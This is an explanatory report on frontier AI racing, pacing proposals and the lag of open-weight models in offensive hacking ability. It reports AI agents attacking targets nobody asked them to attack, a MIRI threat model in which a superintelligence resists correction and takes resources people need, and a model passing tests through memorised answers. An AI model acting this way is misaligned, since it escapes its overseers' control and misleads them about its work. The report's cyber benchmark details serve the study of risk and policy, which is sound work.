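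Governments already use the leading developers' models against other countries. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Officials in Beijing or Tehran would call that misuse by a hostile state, though many Americans would call it defence. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The US government was therefore both Anthropic's customer and its regulator, a position that allows a government to withhold a model from the public while using it in secret. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that intelligence agencies will take over AI regulation by default if civilian agencies lack the staff for it.

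### The case for stopping everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, holds that it hardly matters who is ahead. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, state this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

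Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers train an AI system until it performs well, instead of designing it part by part, they can't tell what goals it has. Training is therefore likely to give it goals that differ from the ones its developers wanted. They think a superintelligence with such goals would have reason to resist correction and to take resources that people need, and that people would lose the resulting conflict. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one. A careful company would use much the same training methods as a careless one, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that stops the work everywhere.

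In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the premise. He thinks the chance of disaster isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that good practice solves most of the problems of today's systems, but he finds no explanation of why it would be enough for superintelligence, or of how Anthropic would notice if it weren't. This complaint is fair, but it also applies in part to MIRI, whose certainty rests on reasoning about systems that nobody has built or tested.

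The other common objection is that a general halt can't happen. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* compares a pause to "unilateral disarmament" and points out that Chinese hackers have already used a freely available model against Taiwanese government websites. This is a strong argument against expecting rivals to give up hacking tools, since a country that secretly keeps them gains an advantage, but it is weaker against MIRI's case for a halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced. That dilemma disappears if the winner loses control of what it builds, because winning is then worth nothing. Governments would have to believe this, though, and few seem to.

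The objection that restraint amounts to unilateral disarmament fits some proposals better than others. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, but would not restrict construction in China. The kind of agreement MIRI wants would also bind China, and it would need inspectors in both countries and some way to punish cheating.

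### The case for keeping careful developers ahead

Anthropic's founders took the danger seriously but drew a different conclusion. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a middle way. He argues that staying out would deprive people of the benefits or hand AI to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast would be reckless.

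A lead is supposed to let a company study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models before anyone else encounters it, give defenders early access to those models, and wait while it improves its safeguards if no rival is close behind. Amodei puts most weight on setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

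In his November essay he says this does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and that the method works to some extent from second place. But he still applies the racing argument to countries, and thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to come with limits on chip sales to China and better protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, so that China can't overtake the United States and its allies.

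Suppose a careful and a careless developer are both trying to build a system that could escape control. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe, calculated from invented numbers, to show what the disagreement depends on.

| | Chance that the careful developer is first | Risk if it is | Risk if the careless one is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer doesn't race | 40% | 5% | 20% | 14% |
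| It races, and haste adds no risk | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| It races, and haste doubles both risks | 80% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Nobody knows how to build it safely, no race | 40% | 95% | 99% | 97.4% |
| The same, with a race | 80% | 95% | 99% | 95.8% |

In the first three rows, racing helps as long as haste raises both risks by less than 75%. Someone who thinks the two developers differ a lot and that haste adds little risk will want the careful one to lead. In the last two rows, which are close to MIRI's view, racing changes the result by less than two percentage points, so almost the only thing that helps is for nobody to build the system.

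### Spending a lead

The calculation leaves out how far ahead the careful developer is, and a lead improves safety only if it is long enough to allow for delays. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei called this very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half of its lead, and a second would use up the rest.

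Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, so his company's wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what he would require of everyone. The shorter wait is understandable, because a 90-day wait would use up a three-month lead after a single model. It is also good evidence that a lead of this size doesn't leave time for much safety work unless rivals slow down too.

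The company has given up some of its advantage in other ways. According to Constantin's account of the essay, Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. By Anthropic's own figures, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. At least one rival was still advancing, since Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models a day before he announced them.

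Trying to lead can also shorten the time everyone has. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and thezvi argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Suppose that without Anthropic, its rivals would reach some dangerous ability in 36 months. If competition brings them there in 30 and Anthropic gets there in 27, Anthropic has a three-month lead, but everyone outside the industry has nine fewer months before the ability first exists. Anthropic would have to use its three months very well to make up for that, although better safety practices across the industry would also count in its favour.

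It is also unclear who the careful developer is, since OpenAI claims the role as well. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with much of Amodei's diagnosis but doubts that a company in Anthropic's position should decide how fast the industry moves. Anthropic, he writes, was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public while advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even if that is true, outsiders can't easily check it, and a company that wasn't careful could make the same claim.

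### Rivals in the companies' own rules

Leading developers have begun to account for competition in the rules they write for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards those capabilities require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, tell the public about the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

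The reasoning resembles the idea of uplift. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with weak filters, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent little harm, because the criminals will use the other model. This is reasonable, but it lets the developer with the weakest safeguards influence everyone's standards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a comparable model whose filters stop half. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be the more protective company. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

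Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, checked whether each clause of the framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action, and found no demands. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the company's safety group, and they conclude that the framework allows the chief executive to release more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do. The lack of demands is less damning than it sounds because they treat the framework as a PDF file that can't compel anyone, which would be true of any company's voluntary policy, whereas the finding about rivals is specific to what OpenAI wrote.

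OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since the attack on Hugging Face, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026. It still used the framework on 1 September to place Astra in the highest category for cyber capabilities.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. A company that believes in keeping careful developers ahead has a good reason for this change, because pausing alone in a close race would put a developer it considers less careful in the lead. But Amodei describes the race as nearly always close, so the pledge binds Anthropic least in the conditions it usually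 faces. Anthropic also decides what counts as a significant lead.

Together, the two policies give less careful developers a second way to do damage. Criminals may misuse their models, and their presence near the front can also lead other developers to loosen their own rules. This gives the leaders a reason to want common standards beyond any wish to look responsible. In a passage quoted by Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI calls shared standards essential to keep caution from becoming a competitive disadvantage.

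### The calls to pace development

In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Employees across the industry took up the idea at the end of July in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people from leading companies had signed it by 30 July, including Amodei and several chief scientists (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026).

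The signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools that would let the world slow AI development later (Fortune 2026), but they didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Some signatories went further in personal statements. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said companies must coordinate to slow the race.

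In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi also distinguishes between having the means to slow down and using them. He writes that until the attack on Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. He did want companies to move staff and money into safety, which he thought would serve their own interests.

Critics accused the signatories of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, and of being naive about China. They also asked why an industry needed the government's help to stop something it could stop by itself. Part of the answer is that a company can stop its own work but can't make its rivals stop, and in September Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally forbids companies to agree to hold back their products. Companies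 also can't see inside each other's laboratories, and OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals apply similar standards.

The financial cost is another obstacle to slowing AI development. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would be expensive for many people who have never worked on AI.

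OpenAI slowed down alone for a while. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of another. Jakob Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company also had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. His remark could support either side of the debate. If others will soon have such systems, one company's pause protects people only briefly, but the company may also use that time to learn how to protect them.

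In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei supported slowing AI development but not stopping it. He had thought little of the calls for a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up AI development and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety.

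His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators can check whether the company does what it says. Banks already have government supervisors in their offices in much the same way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
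- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon followed. thezvi reports that in practice the evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

### The governments' answer and the proposals of November

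Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the September essay, but Donald Trump did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." It also reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to keep China down through technological barriers. Amodei had given that reading some support by combining his call for cooperation with a demand for tighter export controls, so that from Beijing a plan to slow everyone looks much like a plan to preserve the American lead.

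The refusal was partial. Later in September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and six technology companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and companies are most likely to break it when a rival is close behind.

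Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposes legislation. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block a model after testing it, and every leading company would have to admit embedded evaluators. During a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance its next one. An expert agency would set capability thresholds, which companies could cross only if their safety measures had improved to match, though Diario TI points out that he proposes no values for them. The rules would apply only to the leading companies, which would spare small firms a burden but also exempt a less careful developer just behind the leaders until it caught up.

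OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It would also require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass successive thresholds, and it adds a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Society could relax this limit as people learn to control AI better. The reason given, similar to MIRI's fear, is that even a system with the right goals could slip out of human control if nobody understood it. The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a single number is a poor guide to whether a model can design a virus or break into a bank, so OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

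Some politicians think this is still too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and sees growing demand for restrictions.

Amodei's rule on internal use would close the gap that Leicht and Phillips-Robins identified in the summer, when the government could block a release but knew little about what happened before it. The rule would work only if someone outside the company checked the assessments. thezvi warns that companies could comply only on paper. He thinks Anthropic has already shown how, by writing one safety document for a Californian law and keeping another for its real decisions.

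## How soon others match the leading developers

Amodei's proposed rules would not bind a less careful developer until it caught up with the leaders, so it matters how long catching up takes. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between the first model to reach some capability and the first model from another group to match it. For criminals and terrorists, the lag that matters most is that of open-weight models, which they can download. The British and American governments both measure this lag, so far mainly for hacking. The strongest open-weight models they test are Chinese, so their results also give a rough estimate of how far behind China is.

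### Four to seven months in mid-2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports two kinds of test. The first uses 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight need a security specialist with ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

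In the second, harder test, the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated company network that AISI built. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts at it.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On the simulated network it got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was released. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had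 lagged by six to ten months.

The gap seems to have narrowed, but the evidence for a trend is thin because the recent data include only two open-weight models. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such networks and because a model that stalls halfway may either lack the hacking skill for the next step or have lost track of a long plan.

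The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calculates lags differently. It borrows a method from school examinations, where examiners estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the task's difficulty. CAISI's charts use a scale on which 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves 20% of tasks at some level of difficulty, its odds are 1 to 4. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 4, so it solves about 71%. The lag is then the time since an American model first had about the same ability as the follower.

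CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability, and to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind in overall ability and four months behind in hacking. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A Lyptus Research study, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones in hacking.

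Lyptus measured a model's ability by the length of task it succeeds at in half its attempts, counted in a human expert's working time. It found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models' lag behind the best closed models is also 5.7 months, so an open model should manage tasks about half as long, such as 90 minutes when the best closed model can do three hours. The difference in hours could keep growing for years even if the lag stayed at 5.7 months.

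These figures fall between the two positions in the debate about adaptation. Most are slightly longer than Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months at most", and those for hacking, at least, are below the upper end of Toner's "months or years".

### Has an open model matched the jump of April 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. All the lags above come from comparisons with earlier models. Nobody can calculate a lag until the follower has caught up, so an average of completed lags leaves out every capability that no follower has matched yet, and those are likely to have the longest lags.

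The best evidence on the April jump comes from ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from early ones such as crashing the program to the last, arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

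Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

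Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that, by the company's own measurement, the new model more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in two months. The table combines these results, but the testers used different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Tester |
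|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open), second test | 24.4% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Strongest American models in July 2026, average | 76.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |

Anthropic then ran its own comparison. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is too small to show that either model is better. With human researchers guiding it, GLM-5.3 also found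 several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that let a malicious web page read any file on the visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if people come to see open-weight models as dangerous. But its result agrees with Z.ai's own figures, and Z.ai has no reason to make its model look dangerous, though it does have a reason to make it look capable. CAISI also tested the model and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counting back from August, that puts the model roughly level with the leading American systems of April.

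Irregular, an AI security company, tests whether models can plan and carry out attacks whose stages depend on one another. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of its scenarios. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 did the same that summer. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, although the two sets of scenarios weren't identical.

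An open-weight model has very probably matched Mythos Preview at one part of the April jump, turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and it took between four and five months. The case that open models have caught up at long attacks through a network is weaker. They can complete some of these attacks, but much less reliably than the best closed models.

Two tests published in November suggest a smaller gap between the leading developers and their followers. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks for AI models to attack. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the goals and a DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which retells a report in Wired. Most of the difference came from the harder network, where the attacker had to break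 into one company to reach another. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals there and DeepSeek's met 21.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security testing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications. GLM-5.3 found 86%, as did the best of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each set of applications contained 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw. Anthropic's models weren't in the comparison, and the task was easier than attacking Chrome because every model received a list of leads to follow.

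By then the leaders had advanced again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network that AISI built with no planned way in and with many of the protections a careful company would use. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face in July, had failed every time. The network had no security team watching it, a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Even so, the leaders had gained a capability they lacked in the summer, which opened a new gap between them and other developers.

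### Why an old capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Toner's argument against nonproliferation relies on old capabilities becoming cheap to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why this happens in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Chips give more computing power per dollar each year, and better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing power. Together, these trends lower the cost of training a model to any fixed level of performance.

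As it gets cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance, more actors can afford to do so. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which everyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The leading developers benefit from this too, and they spend more each year because each extra dollar now buys more. A capability that was at the frontier two years ago therefore becomes cheap while reaching the current frontier becomes more expensive.

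If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a training run that costs *C*₀ today will cost

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

after *t* years. For a run that costs $100 million at first, the result depends heavily on *r*.

| Years later | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
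| 3 | $3.7 million | $0.46 million |

An organisation with $1 million to spend has to wait a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half years at the faster one.

Suppose that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, that a follower always spends $10 million, and that the leader starts at $100 million and triples its budget every year. After about two years and a month, the follower can train a model as good as the leader's first one. By then the leader is spending $1 billion, which buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. The follower has matched the old capability, but the leader now spends 100 times as much as the follower instead of ten times. The example illustrates Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets.

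*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better methods alone had halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about five to 14 months. After three years, matching the performance of a $100 million training run would cost about $0.7 million at the fast end of that range and $17 million at the slow end. The higher figure is still beyond nearly every criminal group, though cheaper chips would lower both. The study measured performance by how well models predict text, so the cost of matching a specific skill such as hacking could fall faster or slower.

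The $0.46 million figure for the training run also leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and it applies only if the follower knows the methods that made training cheaper. Leading companies keep some of those methods secret.

Followers have taken months, not years, to match the leaders, and the table only partly explains this. The companies close behind the leaders are large, and their budgets aren't fixed. CAISI puts Z.ai's market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. These companies can also learn from the leaders' products and published research, and distillation may help as well. They don't always need a new training run either. Z.ai's description of its model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, in which a developer refines a model it has already built. The company also writes that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. If both claims are right,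 a developer can more than double a dangerous ability in two months without fully intending to and without paying for the most expensive stage again.

The falling cost of training matters less for terrorists and gangs than it seems, because they don't have to wait until they can afford a training run themselves. They only need one developer that can afford it and is willing to publish the weights, and each year more developers can afford it.

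Using a model also gets cheaper. In AISI's comparison, on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. These figures are based on advertised prices, which a company may set low to win customers. Vals found a similar pattern in November, when an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

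Attacks also become cheaper with newer versions of the same company's model. Defeating AISI's hardened network cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about a third of the time. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of Z.ai's model, public information about two flaws, one in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

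A model that is cheap to use may still need more than a home computer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. A gang can rent such chips or pay a hosting company, but both leave records. Neither government's lag figures cover the later stage at which a gaming chip is enough, as in Toner's example.

### What makes a measured lag too long or too short

Test results depend on the tools, instructions and budget that testers give a model, and a model with poor support looks weaker than it is. Getting the most out of a model is called elicitation. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without Z.ai's instruction on how to format answers.

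A model can become much more capable when it is allowed to process more text or given better software. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) instead of two million, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. On Lyptus's trend, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than the lag between open and closed models. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion unaided. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that a model ranked 15th matched Mythos when the firm gave it an attack harness, which is software that organises the steps of an attack.

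A criminal with a cheap open-weight model and good software might be less than four months behind the frontier. This depends on whether weaker models gain as much as stronger ones from a larger budget, which isn't certain. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the 11th step on AISI's network, then stalled with plenty of its budget left. Someone with access to a closed model can use the same software, so better elicitation doesn't always narrow the gap.

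Contamination usually makes a lag look too short. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or answers were in the model's training data, so the model can remember a solution instead of working one out. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so contamination distorts the lag only if it helps one side more than the other.

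There is some evidence that contamination, where models have seen test problems in training, inflates open models' scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. However, open models also did well on web applications that A Security built specially for its test, which no model could have seen before. Contamination also can't explain an attack on a previously unknown browser flaw.

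Easy tests also hide gaps. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. Both scores were so near the maximum that the test could hardly have separated the models, however much their abilities differed. Lags also vary by skill. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that found it competitive on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, so describing it as two months behind would be fair only for the structured tasks.

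The measured lag also depends on the starting date. AISI and CAISI count from a closed model's release, but its developer has it earlier. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when OpenAI explained the attack on Hugging Face in July, it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after release, the lag is five months from release but seven from when the capability first existed. The extra two months help a hospital only if the company warns it or lets the hospital's defenders use the model.

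The date when the lag ends is also uncertain. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 to customers on 14 August but, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. The lag ended on 14 August for people who can use a hosted Chinese model, but lasted until the weights were released for those who needed to change the model or run it unobserved.

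The largest gap in the evidence is biology, where the argument for restricting open-weight models is strongest. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model could therefore do badly on this test of safeguards by readily giving instructions for growing a virus, even if they were wrong and of little use to a terrorist. CAISI's science tests include some biology, and GLM-5.2 was close behind the leaders on them, scoring 74.5% on olympiad questions against 83% for Mythos Preview. Those questions have short written answers and don't test practical laboratory skills.

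The six-month general lag is therefore the best available guess for biology, though the actual lag could be longer or shorter. The training methods that now drive progress work well for hacking, because a computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked and the developer can train on millions of attempts. An experiment with a virus takes days or weeks and needs a laboratory, which could slow the followers. But much of the knowledge is in published papers that every developer can use, which could help followers catch up sooner.

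## How the safety practices of developers differ

A developer that matches the leaders' abilities within months may or may not be as careful. Evidence of its care includes what it promises in writing, what its models refuse to do, what protection remains once someone has downloaded a model, and how it responds when it finds a danger. Companies that do well on one of these measures often do badly on another, so a single ranking from careful to careless would hide these differences.

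### Written promises

Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set out how a company intends to manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

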